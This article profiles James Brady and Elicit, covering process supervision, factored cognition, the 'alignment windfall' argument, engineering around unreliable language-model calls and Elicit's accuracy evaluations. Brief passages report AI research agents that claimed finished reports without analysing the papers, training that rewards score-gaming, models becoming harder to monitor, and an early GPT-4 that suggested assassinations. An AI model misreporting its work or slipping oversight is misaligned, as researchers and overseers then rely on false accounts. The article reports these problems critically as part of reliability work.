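# James Brady on building reliable and transparent AI research tools at Elicit

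## James Brady, Elicit and the argument for AI that works in visible steps

James Brady is a software engineer who ran engineering at Elicit, a company whose software helps researchers find, sort and summarise scientific papers. It relies on language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in answer to a written instruction, called a prompt. These models write false statements as fluently as true ones, which is a serious fault in a tool for scientists. Elicit responded by breaking research into small steps that a person can inspect one by one. Brady thought that if this design also makes powerful AI safer, and if customers will pay for it, then companies have a selfish reason to build safer AI. That claim belongs to the field of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

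Brady came to AI from conventional software. He left IBM in 2008 for the start-up programme Y Combinator, founded companies, took a team to the payments firm Square to build its payroll product, and then became vice-president of technology at Spring, which runs a commerce platform for online creators. *How To Hire AI Engineers*, a June 2024 article and podcast by Brady and Wiggins, describes how he left that career after about 15 years. He saw GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as something categorically new, and considered going back to university for a master's degree. In 2021 he decided instead to found a company that would build products from research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. He asked Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Elicit, to be an adviser. Stuhlmüller suggested that he run Elicit's engineering team, which Brady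 later called "a much better idea". Elicit's *Our team* page now lists him as Head of Government Partnerships, with Justin Reppert in charge of engineering.

### From Ought to Elicit

Elicit began inside Ought, a nonprofit research lab that had ten people in August 2022. Ought had started with pure alignment experiments but found them hard to learn from, because when one failed, the team could not tell whether the method was wrong or the task was unsuitable. Building a product for real users settled which tasks mattered. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question session that month, the team also described drawbacks of this approach. They might learn nothing about alignment from building the feature customers find most useful, and sometimes the best way to fix a product is to use a bigger model. One member of the team guessed that such choices would be harder "if we were a for-profit".

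Thirteen months later, Ought (2023) announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a stated public purpose. Ought sold the new company its intellectual property, transferred most of its staff and kept a stake. Three independent directors (Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt) decided to sell, guided by an outside valuation. Elicit had raised $9 million and reported that more than 200,000 researchers used the product each month, up from roughly 10,000 at the time of the question session.

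Elicit's designers modelled much of the product on the systematic review, a study that gathers and combines all the research on a question by a documented procedure. The reviewer first searches databases for every paper that might be relevant, which can mean thousands of papers. The reviewer then screens these papers against written criteria, such as randomised trials only or adult patients only, and drops those that fail. The next step is data extraction, in which the reviewer records the same facts from each remaining paper, such as the number of participants and the dose. The last is synthesis, in which the reviewer combines these facts into an answer and states how well the evidence supports it.

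Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay Brady commented on in draft, gives an everyday example. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements specifies the kind of iron and the benefit they have in mind, then searches for papers. They check whether each study's participants resembled them, whether it was a randomised trial and whether its risk of bias is tolerable. They discard any study that fails a test and summarise the rest. If none remain, they broaden the question and search again.

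### Splitting a question until a machine can answer it

A person who follows that procedure may never find out whether the answer was right, but they trust it because of how they reached it. Ought made this a general principle. Process supervision means checking or training an AI system on the steps it takes, whereas supervising outcomes means training or judging it by its final results. In Ought's example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the modules and the deployment plan, not because they had watched a hundred similar telescopes unfold.

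Ought preferred supervising a system's process to supervising its outcomes, partly because the outcomes for many important questions arrive too late to learn from. A forecast of a policy's effects, for example, might take thirty years to grade. Ought also worried that, even where outcomes are available, training on a score rewards any trick that raises it. Finding steps worth supervising is difficult, so Ought relied on factored cognition, which splits a hard question into small questions that people or machines can answer and check separately.

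Brady gave an example in the 2022 session, when Yonatan Cale, a software developer, asked what a typical task for one small component would look like. Brady started with a question reviewers often ask, which is whether a study was double-blind. In a double-blind study neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment, so the question splits into one about each group. The question about participants splits again, into whether the study used a placebo (a dummy treatment) and whether participants knew if they were in the placebo group. For the placebo question, the system searches for paragraphs that deal with placebos, then checks whether each one states that there was a placebo. At this stage a model only has to answer a simple question about a single paragraph. Brady said it might return a confidence level and the passages most relevant to the answer.

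When the system wrongly reports that a study was double-blind, visible steps let a reader see whether the search for paragraphs missed the methods section or a model misread a sentence shown on the screen. With only a "yes", the reader would have to read the paper to investigate. The error may also come from how the question was split. A trial that compares two active drugs in identical capsules can be double-blind without a placebo, so a system that treated the placebo question as decisive would get the answer wrong even if every paragraph-level answer were correct. Visible steps don't prevent that mistake, but someone who knows about trials can notice it in them.

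Some experimental support for process supervision came from mathematics. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared reward models, which grade another model's work during training, on a standard set of maths problems. Grading each step gave significantly better performance than grading only the result, even when the researchers judged performance by results. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far this finding would apply beyond mathematics. A mathematical step is right or wrong in a way that a judgement such as "this trial has a tolerable risk of bias" is not. Ought itself admitted that the history of machine learning was evidence against process supervision. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had begun with structured systems, but these were overtaken by systems trained end to end, with every part adjusted to improve the final result.

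The idea still spread. *Thoughts on process based supervision* describes how the writer Holden Karnofsky took it up, citing Stuhlmüller and his co-founder Jungwon Byun but giving Christiano most of the credit. It notes that by January 2025 the idea was also called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

### Alignment windfalls

Brady set out the business side of the argument in a February 2024 essay. It starts from a standard worry about the alignment tax, which is the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with making a system aligned and not merely useful. For example, training an image classifier to withstand deliberately misleading pictures can make it worse on ordinary ones. Brady defined an alignment tax more narrowly, as an investment that a company expects to help align transformative AI (roughly, AI powerful enough to remake the economy) but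 that on balance lowers the company's profits over the next 3 to 12 months. An alignment windfall is an investment with the same expected benefit for alignment that on balance raises profits over the same period.

Both definitions depend on what the company expects, and its expectations about revenue are easier to check than those about alignment. Revenue shows up within the year, but it may stay unclear for a long time whether a method helped align some later, much more powerful system, and a company has a strong incentive to judge that in its own favor.

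Brady described companies as optimisers. By his figures, perhaps 90% of startups fail and 1.5% reach a solid outcome, but together they search the legal and ethical landscape for unused ways to make money. In AI, the potential reward is so large that anything slowing a company down starts to look like waste. Safety measures that cost money are therefore at constant risk, and the risk grows as less cautious competitors arrive.

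Brady thought, though, that companies can see, and therefore search, only a small part of the landscape. Startups plan a month or two ahead and mostly improve what already works. A startup that made a valuable discovery by chance would keep it secret as long as it could. Academics have more freedom to try odd ideas and publish them, but many lack the data and computing power that modern machine learning needs.

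Companies' behaviour can therefore be changed either by changing the payoffs or by telling people about payoffs they have missed. Regulation changes the payoffs by making unsafe approaches expensive. Brady's example was the 2023 US executive order on AI, which he expected to make adversarial testing compulsory for builders of large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which shows how quickly such incentives can disappear. Public awareness can make safety a selling point, as Volvo did with crumple zones and airbags, but Brady doubted that the public knew enough about AI for this to work yet. AI companies were still mainly trying to avoid embarrassments like the factual error in a launch advert that briefly cost Alphabet, Google's parent, $100 billion in market value. A reputation for safety also helps with hiring. To make people aware of payoffs they had missed, Brady wanted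 more technical research on cheap alignment methods and more companies built to exploit windfalls, so that others could see them working.

His most familiar example of a windfall was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they prefer. It costs money (Brady cited an estimate of 5 to 20% of the total for one early OpenAI model) but pays for itself by making a product that people want. Nathan Labenz, a volunteer tester, had tried a "purely helpful" early version of GPT-4 and found that it would suggest assassinations as a way to slow AI progress. Further training on feedback made it fit to sell. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the same episode but notes that human feedback had produced the alarming version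 too. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible and, in a later round, to be harmless, so whether the technique yields a windfall depends on what the raters reward.

Brady also listed interpretability tools, since a company that sells them profits from making their output truthful, though he noted the fear that understanding networks better will also help people build more powerful ones. The example he cared most about was factored cognition. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on what they publish, so an answer that only sounds plausible is of little use to them. He argued that for Elicit, building a truthful and transparent system is the same job as building a valuable product, and the company had no separate team for making the AI reliable. He considered Elicit the best example of an alignment windfall at the time. Two years earlier he had called such things "safety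 attractors" and said he wanted others to adopt the approach "because it's in their self-interest, not because it's safe".

He did not think markets would be enough. The essay supports regulation and compares AI safety to the Swiss cheese model of clinical accidents, in which each layer of defence has holes, but several layers together protect patients because their holes do not line up.

### Objections

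Cale had raised the most direct objection in 2022, arguing that checking each component's output does not stop the components themselves from being misaligned. He also asked why a method that could make a small black box safe shouldn't be used on a large one. Stuhlmüller replied, in a comment included in the forum listing *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, that smaller models leave less room for unnoticed scheming and that researchers have a better chance of understanding their insides. He added that a narrow task makes it easier to collect plenty of relevant feedback and to deliberately attack the component to find failures. He conceded that Ought would never get rid of end-to-end training entirely, and claimed only that having less of it helps.

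This answer is reasonable for a component that reads one paragraph about placebos. It is weaker for the component that decides how to split the question and combine the answers, and that component's role has grown. Stuhlmüller said in 2026 that the Elicit app increasingly looked like one smart agent directing many others on simpler jobs that do not need the largest model.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that hard problems could be split into parts at all. He made the case in 2022 in what he called an uncharitable rant, and part of his evidence came from an earlier experiment in which Ought had people solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each person worked for about five minutes, left notes in a shared document and passed it on. According to a participant who spoke to Wentworth, people spent their minutes trying to catch up and kept repeating one another's work,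 until somebody ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle alone in five minutes. Wentworth thought that anyone who had worked in a company of more than a dozen people would have expected this. An engineer who joined the discussion offered an explanation from his own projects, where the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, which only someone who understood both would spot.

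Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted that the relay would go badly, but he was more hopeful about machines. He argued that copies of one model have less reason to play politics with each other, and that designers can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures but said that if so much depended on it, people should be testing it.

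Wentworth's objection only slightly weakens the case for Elicit as a product. He allowed that production lines divide well, and that some experiments had succeeded by choosing tasks that were easy to divide and fixing the division in advance. A systematic review is that kind of task, because methodologists spent decades writing down how to divide it. The objection is stronger against Brady's hope, also from 2022, that factored cognition would extend to journalism, think-tanks and policy work. It also weakens his use of Elicit as proof that the approach works for high-stakes AI in general, since alignment research itself has no agreed procedure to copy.

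Guest and colleagues, writing for governments and charitable funders two months before Brady's essay appeared, raise a different problem. Companies already have strong reasons to make their systems more useful, so alignment work that mainly adds usefulness is less likely to be neglected, and a funder who pays for it may only replace work that a company would have done anyway. This suggests that companies would pursue a true windfall without being urged to. Brady's account of short-sighted and secretive companies partly answers this, because such companies can miss a profitable opportunity until someone points it out. But once other firms have noticed that transparent research tools sell, promoting them further does little, and the funder's money is better spent on safety work that will never be profitable. Guest and colleagues also warn that some alignment efforts create a false sense of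 security, a risk that seems real for a product whose orderly steps may look more reliable than they are.

### The premise in 2026

Brady had offered factored cognition as an alternative to solving harder problems with ever bigger models. The bigger models came anyway, and Elicit rebuilt its product to use them. The founders, Stuhlmüller and Byun, gave their later view in a June 2026 interview with Labenz, *Radically Better Reasoning*, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Stuhlmüller joked that they had favoured process "when we were young and naive", then defended the reason for it with a test from that week. He had told several AI research agents to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, and afterwards asked how many they had analysed. The typical reply was an apology for not having done it, a failure that someone reading only the report would have missed. He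 blamed training that rewards how the finished report looks. He acknowledged that this was an anecdote, and he has a competing product and gave no figures for each system.

Elicit's remedy is a small programming language. The agent writes a short program in it (screen all these papers, then extract these facts from all of them), and the system runs that program as written, so the model can't stop before every paper is covered. Byun said the aim was for document 9,999 to get the same treatment as document 5, and that no other model could guarantee this. Stuhlmüller was more cautious, saying that Anthropic seemed to have launched a workflows feature with similar properties. That would fit Brady's forecast that others would adopt the approach out of self-interest, although nothing in the interview suggests that Anthropic got the idea from Elicit. The guarantee is only that the screening step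 runs on every paper, and the model can still screen a paper wrongly.

Readers may now see less of what happens inside each step. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Stuhlmüller already had limited trust in models' written reasoning and preferred to look at their tool calls, the logged requests an agent makes to open a file or run a search. If the log shows that an agent never opened a paper's methods section, a reader knows to distrust what it reports about the methods, even if its written reasoning looks sound.

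The founders had also changed their minds about how people should check the steps. Around 2021 Ought built a tool called ICE, the Interactive Composition Explorer, to display everything a language-model program had done. Byun said they learned from it that reading a long record from start to finish is an inefficient way to find mistakes. Independent checks work better, such as testing whether the conclusions contradict one another or how much they change when an input changes. Stuhlmüller wanted AI systems to deliver "certificates of reasoning" with their answers, like mathematical proofs, which anyone can verify without knowing how the author found them. He thought hardly anyone had worked out what such a certificate would contain outside mathematics. He called it an open question whether it is better to check outputs or processes.

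Elicit's newest attempt at the problem is what Stuhlmüller calls world models, though he doesn't much like the name. When a friend had cancer, he used Elicit to gather the literature and still had about 5,000 relevant papers after filtering, too many for a model to reason about coherently in one go. He wants the software to build an explicit account of such evidence, perhaps as a diagram of causes or a spreadsheet, and to revise it as papers come in. People could then inspect the account and use it to work out what would happen under a different treatment, and the answers would have to agree with each other. The hard part is keeping a diagram and a spreadsheet consistent when both describe the same thing, and he said Elicit had not solved it.

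## What running Elicit taught the team about unreliable language models

Elicit's small, checkable steps require many more calls to a language model than a single question would, and any call can go wrong. Brady described the consequences in a June 2024 article and podcast about hiring engineers, made with Adam Wiggins. Wiggins had co-founded Heroku, a service for running web applications, and was working at Elicit as what he called an internal journalist. Their account is testimony from people who ran one product, and they published no logs, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does elsewhere.

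### Slow, malformed and changeable answers

Shortly before the recording, Brady checked how long Elicit's model calls were taking. He said their P90 latency, the time within which 90% of calls finish, normally varied tenfold within half an hour or an hour. It might be 4 seconds at noon, for instance, and 40 seconds by one o'clock, with a tenth of calls taking even longer. Splitting a task into several calls makes a slow one more likely. If an answer depends on three calls in a row, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the P90, about 27% of answers will include at least one slow call.

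The content of the models' responses was also unpredictable. When Elicit's software requested JSON, a standard format that stores data as labelled fields, a model might return something close to JSON that a person could read but a program would reject. The same prompt, sent twice to the same model, could produce very different answers. Brady did not regard all of this unpredictability as a fault, since unpredictable ideas are part of what people want from a language model.

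Brady thought the models' unreliability changed where engineers have to be careful. Programmers learn early to check whatever users type, because people enter all sorts of odd things. After those checks, the inner parts of a conventional program, such as its database queries, behave predictably, and an engineer can trace a fault to its source. An application built on language models has an unpredictable component at its centre, and engineers can trace a fault only as far as the model. Brady said they therefore had to think defensively "downwards as well as upwards". Elicit looked for this habit in job applicants. The coding exercise might ask them to cancel work already under way when a user closed the browser tab, and the design interview might ask how their system would handle the failure of one of its machines.

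### Old remedies in a new place

Brady said none of Elicit's remedies was radically new. Engineers of very large systems had used them for years, but an application built on language models needs them from the first day, even when it has few users.

A call may never return, so a program can set a timeout, after which it stops waiting and treats the call as a failure. Elicit's May 2024 post *Living Documents as a UX Pattern in AI* describes why the length of the timeout is hard to choose. Web developers usually allow thirty seconds, but a model call can take longer, especially when it has to queue. If the timeout is too short, the program gives up on answers that were about to arrive.

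Retrying a request can help with momentary faults. It can also help with malformed output, because a model that gives different answers to the same prompt may get the format right on the second attempt. Running calls in parallel makes up for their slowness. If 3,000 calls took ten seconds each, running them one after another would take more than eight hours, while running a hundred at a time would take about five minutes.

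Elicit also used type checking to catch mistakes before users saw them. The team defined the type of each piece of data, such as a number or a list, once in the server's Python code, and a tool generated matching definitions for the browser's TypeScript code. If someone changes a sample size on the server from a number to a range, browser code that still treats it as a number fails its checks immediately. These checks don't ensure that a language model returns the right type, so the server still has to make the model's output fit the defined type or reject it.

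Checked exceptions help programmers remember to handle errors. An exception is the signal a program raises when something goes wrong, and a checked exception is one that programmers must handle before their code passes an automated check. A function that calls a model might declare that it can time out, hit a usage limit or return unreadable text, and any code that uses the function without handling all three then fails the check. Brady admitted that few programmers like checked exceptions, but he found that they forced the team to think about every way a call could fail.

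A fallback takes over when retrying won't help, such as when a provider's whole service is down. Brady said a second company's model could come within a few percentage points of the first if the team wrote a separate prompt for it. But the team had to maintain that prompt, and code that rarely runs becomes outdated. Elicit kept fallbacks only for some crucial functions where a failure would be very obvious. Wiggins thought the fallbacks had a fair chance of working when needed, since the product had several dozen main paths and the team was changing models and prompts weekly.

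### The search outage

When one of Elicit's main search providers became slow and had outages, the software switched, as designed, to a fallback that returned worse results. This was worst for new users, who had never seen Elicit's normal results and couldn't tell that these were poor. The team debated whether a worse answer was better than none. Brady said that in retrospect they probably should not have had the fallback, and on the Monday before the podcast they replaced it with an error message.

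Brady described the choice as one between always responding, even with a worse answer, and responding only with the best answer the system can give. He thought the right choice depended on the app, the user and the feature. For a literature search, there is a strong case for showing an error message, because a reviewer who sees one can come back later, whereas one who gets a short list of papers may screen and summarise it without learning that important trials were missing.

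### A table with a thousand cells

In 2024 Elicit's users did much of their work in a table, with a row for each paper and a column for each fact to extract. Elicit pointed out that fifty papers and twenty columns make 1,000 cells, and that each cell may take "a handful" of model calls. Suppose, for illustration, that each cell takes three calls and that 1% of calls fail. About 30 of the table's 3,000 calls then fail. If the software retries each failed call once, the expected number of failures drops to 0.3. A second retry reduces it to 0.003, or about one failed call in every 330 tables. The retries add only about 1% to the number of calls.

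That arithmetic holds only if each attempt is independent of the one before, which isn't the case during an outage. If the provider is down throughout, two retries per call turn 3,000 failed calls into 9,000. Failures can also come from the task itself, as when a model fails on the same awkward paper every time.

Retries can add far more than 1% to costs, even without an outage. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step task. A program checked the format of each step and allowed up to three retries. A run with no retries takes three calls. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 calls, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96. A model with a low price per call can therefore lose some of its price advantage by needing more calls.

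Wiggins said that Elicit's engineers worried about this and had to weigh the user's experience against the company's bill. In 2024 Elicit charged customers in credits, 250 per answer in its slower high-accuracy mode, but absorbed the cost of automatic retries because it wanted to charge for value delivered rather than work done. Customers therefore don't pay for faults they never see, and Elicit has a reason to reduce those faults.

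The pricing has since changed. Elicit's *A more powerful Research Agent, with updated usage limits* announced that from July 2026 customers would draw on a monthly pool of usage, because a quick answer and a long analysis differ too much for a fixed count of tasks to make sense. Usage now depends on the size and complexity of the work, and includes any reruns the user starts. Elicit does not mention automatic retries in its guide to the new limits, so it is unclear whether the 2024 policy still applies.

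### How much control is too much

A disagreement soon after Brady joined Elicit led him to think that the model itself shouldn't be constrained as tightly as possible. The team wanted a model to write text with numbered citations. Brady wanted a structure that would guarantee that every number matched a footnote. Stuhlmüller proposed giving the model a couple of examples and tidying up afterwards with a regular expression, a short formula that finds text matching a pattern, such as a number in square brackets. Brady was unhappy with this because the model "could literally say anything".

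He later called it his starkest introduction to a way of working that Stuhlmüller had practised for much longer. Brady said a model repeats itself or goes off in a random direction if its prompt is too open, but engineers who constrain it too much lose the benefit of its abilities. He had similar doubts about company-wide controls. When the interviewer, swyx, described large firms that route all their AI use through one internal gateway, Brady saw the point for a company whose data must not leave the EU. He said it would not work for Elicit, which needed to switch freely between models and prompts.

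The interviewer said he struggled with the mindset behind the citation story, because the errors are bad when they happen and a team that tests too few examples will sometimes miss them. His objection applies to Brady's original plan as much as to Stuhlmüller's. A pattern match or an enforced structure can confirm that citation 3 has a footnote 3, but neither can check whether the third paper supports the sentence.

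Later experiments suggest that enforcing a structure often replaces obvious errors with hidden ones. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, compared asking for JSON in the prompt with forcing the model to produce it. Forcing gave more output in the right format, but more of that output was wrong. Retries do not help with these errors because the program does not detect them.

Larger models have the same weakness. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and found that they nearly always followed the required structure, but even the best got only 83.0% of values exactly right when working from text. The scoring is strict, so a model gets no credit for writing "United States" where the answer key has "American". But some errors matter more to a researcher. In one example, a model adds "American" to a description of a country music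 artist although the source text doesn't support it, and a format check wouldn't catch the mistake.

### Brady's forecasts

In the podcast, Brady also guessed what would change over the next five years, calling it a "hot take". He expected that people would be able to build good applications without wording prompts very carefully, so skill at prompt wording would not give anyone a lasting advantage. He thought that working out what to ask the model would stay difficult for longer, as would coping with slow and unreliable calls, since even conventional engineering had no accepted way of doing that at massive scale. The five years run to 2029, so the evidence so far covers about half of them.

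Brady looks partly right about wording. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites work from 2021 in which small changes to a prompt's structure shifted performance by up to 30%, and its title makes clear that the problem persisted. According to the review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), newer models may no longer need handcrafted examples but can still react to changes in phrasing or in the format a user requests. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison of 22 models in which prompting strategy mattered more than model size, which seems to count against Brady. But as Verma points out, four of the five strategies compared also switched on built-in controls over the output format, so wording was only part of what differed.

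Stuhlmüller described a related weakness in the June 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview. A model might put the chance of a clinical trial failing at 30%, then change its estimate as soon as the user asks whether it has considered the average failure rate. An expert would usually have considered that rate already. He said he could not predict what would sway a model, and that the problem would be easier to fix if he could.

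Brady's forecast about framing has proved more accurate. Verma's task required each item to have an identifier that began with a letter. When an item's name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned "888_7th_avenue", which matched the name but broke the rule. Rewording the prompt would not have settled the problem, because nobody had decided what to do with names that begin with a number.

Elicit's hiring reflects the same lesson. In *Coding Assistants in Technical Interviews*, from January 2024, Elicit welcomed AI help as long as the candidate understood the resulting code. By March 2026, when it published *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, all its engineers were spending most of their day directing teams of AI agents, and current tools could solve most of the old interview tasks within a couple of minutes. Elicit now looked for "steering, not just prompting". One strong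 candidate spent the first ten minutes planning and noticed a gap in the specification that most others had missed. Weaker candidates approved large changes they could not have read. But Elicit added that checking a model's code by hand, a safeguard engineers now rely on, may one day be as pointless as checking the machine instructions a compiler produces.

Language models are still unreliable, though the ways they fail have changed. In Verma's August 2026 study, 1,126 of 3,997 attempts (28%) failed the format check. That figure includes retries and some older, weaker models, and Verma deliberately left out the structured-output modes that providers now offer. In many of the failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in code-formatting marks. When Verma stripped the marks from 681 such answers, only 48% passed. Most of the others also broke a second rule, typically a length limit, so the kind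 of clean-up Stuhlmüller had favoured would have rescued fewer than half of these answers.

The providers' own modes do much better. GPT-5.6 followed the required structure on 98.8% of the 2,761 prompts in a test described in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026). At that rate, a thousand-cell table with one call per cell would still have about 12 malformed answers. The test also had to fall back to a plainer output mode when a provider rejected a request, sometimes only because of a usage limit.

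Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested an AI agent on real machine-learning research problems and found a "capability-reliability gap". The agent sometimes did very well but beat the existing method on the main task in only 1 of 15 runs.

Elicit ran into a version of this gap when it automated its own engineering. A staff member can react to a feature request on Slack with an emoji, and a system called "the line" then writes a specification, builds the feature, records a video of a test, reviews the code and releases it. Stuhlmüller said in June 2026 that it was completing 30 to 50 issues a week without human help. The system also has to judge which changes are simple enough to go through without a person. If it were right only 80% of the time, he said, it would break the live product too often. At 40 changes a week, eight that needed a person would go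 through without one. Elicit therefore errs towards calling someone in. He wished model providers would offer an ultra-reliable mode that was guaranteed not to make certain kinds of error, which suggests that Brady's third forecast was still sound two years on.

Cost limits what a company can do about this in the meantime. Stuhlmüller was spending about $2,000 a week on models for his own work, which probably put him among the five heaviest users at Elicit, and he doubted he could usefully spend more than three times that. He spent some of it having one company's model check another's answers. He found that this often improved the results quite a bit, but it doubled or tripled the cost for perhaps a quarter of his uses. A company has to pay for such checks on every answer, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong, whereas it pays for a retry only when a call visibly fails.

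## How Elicit measures its own accuracy

Retries and format checks do not catch a correctly formatted answer that gives the wrong dose, so someone has to compare the answer with the paper. Elicit's staff did this by hand for every new feature, and again whenever they changed a prompt or a model. *Trust at scale*, a July 2024 Elicit post by Étienne Fortier-Dubois with feedback from Brady, describes how the company shifted most of this checking to language models.

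Fortier-Dubois compared ways of testing by their scale, trust and flexibility. A test has scale if the team can rerun it quickly and cheaply after each change. It has trust if its verdicts are accurate and fit the task's purpose, and flexibility if it can handle new kinds of question. Experts give trustworthy verdicts, but they are scarce and expensive. Elicit tried contractors from Surge AI, who cost less but generally lacked specialist knowledge. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) reported only 38% agreement between non-expert contractors on which academic claims were unsupported.

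Public benchmarks such as SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions and human answers, are quick to run, but their questions differ from those Elicit's customers ask. Elicit could write its own questions, but ordinary code can score only what a programmer can express as a rule. Unit tests, small automatic checks of a program's output, have the same limit.

### Grading with a language model

Elicit's solution was auto-evaluation, in which one language model grades another's output. Fortier-Dubois's example was a 2019 trial of ashwagandha, a herb used in traditional Indian medicine. When asked to identify the trial's intervention, Elicit answered that participants took an extract called Shoden beads for eight weeks, in two daily tablets that together supplied 21 mg of withanolide glycosides. To test the answer, Elicit gives the grading model the full paper, presents the answer as a student's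 work and asks whether it is accurate, yes or no.

Since the grader may be wrong too, Elicit runs a meta-evaluation. People score a set of answers, and the team measures how often the grader agrees with them. If the grader approves far more answers than people do, the team changes its prompt or picks another model, then measures again. Fortier-Dubois estimated that this takes less than a day, after which the grader runs on its own. The agreement rate can still mislead, because if 90 of 100 answers are right, a grader that approves everything will agree with people 90% of the time and catch no mistakes.

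For data extraction, Elicit adds a gold standard, which is an answer that a person has verified. For the ashwagandha trial, this answer includes the extract, the 21 mg daily dose and the eight-week duration. The grader then only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing, which is easier than checking one answer against a whole paper. It should accept Elicit's answer, because the brand name and number of tablets in it are just extra detail. Elicit asks for a strict match on facts such as age or duration, and a looser one on answers such as a summary of the introduction. By July 2024, Elicit had hundreds of verified answers, and its main measure of accuracy was the share of its own answers that matched them.

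Fortier-Dubois acknowledged that models tend to favour their own writing when they grade. Elicit sometimes got more trustworthy results by having an Anthropic model grade an OpenAI model's output, or the reverse. Changing the grader or its prompt requires a new meta-evaluation and makes old scores harder to compare with new ones, so Elicit was still grading extractions with older versions of GPT-4.

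The gold standards also contained errors, which staff corrected when they found them in detailed results. Finding errors this way may raise scores. If people recheck a gold answer mainly when Elicit's answer differs from it, they will fix the errors that lowered Elicit's score but miss the ones Elicit also made.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Ought had already used gold standards to test whether breaking a question into steps makes the answer more accurate. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) starts from the method Elicit used at the time, in which one model picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and another answered from it. The team ran this method on papers with known answers, traced failures to particular steps, improved those steps and ran it again. Fortier-Dubois wrote most of the gold standards, and Brady helped two of the authors manage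 their work. The final scores come from papers the team had set aside for testing.

| Task | Answers tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Name the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Name the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Say how well each group kept to its treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
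| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The old method got 14 trials wrong on the first task. All 14 had a placebo, but the model had read the wrong paragraph. The new version checked every paragraph and combined the results. It also had a second branch, which listed the trial's groups and checked whether any of them received a placebo. This branch contributed almost nothing, because whenever it found a placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have guessed which group they were in. The problem was visible in the record of steps but not in the final score of 98%.

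The table is weaker evidence for decomposition than it first appears. A simple program that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first task, but only 10% on the second. On the fifth task, the papers gave no information for 79 of the 135 groups, so a system that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, better than the starting method. Some of the gains also had little to do with splitting the question. On the language-processing papers, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and adding worked examples to the prompt raised it to 69%.

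George and Stuhlmüller, who thanked Brady for early discussions, looked for hallucinations in summaries, which have no single correct wording. They counted a statement as a hallucination if the source did not support it, even if it was true. Their method splits a summary into claims, estimates the probability that the sources support each one, and multiplies the probabilities. For example, if each of eight claims has a 95% chance of being supported, there is a 66% chance that all of them are, assuming that errors in different claims are independent.

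They first tested it on HaluEval, a public test in which half the summaries contain a planted error. With ChatGPT, checking each claim separately gave 71.2% accuracy, compared with 61.2% when the model reasoned about the summary as a whole. With the stronger GPT-4, the gain was much smaller, from 75.5% to 76.2%, which counts against the expectation that decomposition becomes more valuable as models improve.

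They then had models summarise eight abstracts for each of 200 real Elicit searches. One abstract said that researchers had investigated whether a group of family doctors secured shorter waiting times for patients, and the summary reported that the doctors had done so. GPT-4 averaged an estimated 0.84 hallucinations per summary, and 0.46 after it revised its text using a critique of each unsupported sentence. Claude 2's estimated average fell from 1.55 to 0.95. Simply asking GPT-4 to find and fix its own mistakes raised the number detected by more than a third.

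George and Stuhlmüller corrected all these estimates for GPT-4's mistakes. They inspected about a hundred of its verdicts and agreed every time it labeled a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it labeled one unsupported. They therefore cut every count of unsupported claims by a third, both before and after revision. The same kind of check was used to guide the revisions and to count the remaining errors, so some of the improvement may come from sentences that passed the check without becoming more accurate.

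### The March 2025 evaluation

Two years later Elicit tested its new Systematic Review product against 58 published reviews. In screening, it kept 93.6% of the relevant papers (its sensitivity) and rejected 62.8% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity). At those rates, if a search returned 10,000 abstracts and 200 were relevant, the tool would keep 187 relevant papers and lose 13, but it would also keep 3,646 irrelevant ones. About 5% of the papers it kept would be relevant (its precision).

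The relevant papers came from the reviews themselves. To find irrelevant papers, Elicit searched Consensus, another academic search engine, for each review's question and removed any results that a language model judged too relevant. Removing the closest matches makes the rest easier to reject. But papers that a search engine returns for the review's own question are mostly on topic, so they may be harder to reject than the stray results of a keyword search. The 62.8% could therefore be too high or too low for a real review.

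Elicit traced half of the wrongly rejected papers to badly worded screening criteria, which its own software had written. It argued that a careful reviewer would correct the criteria before screening, and estimated real-world sensitivity at about 96.4%. That estimate is fair for such a reviewer, but someone who accepts the suggested criteria unchanged should expect the lower figure.

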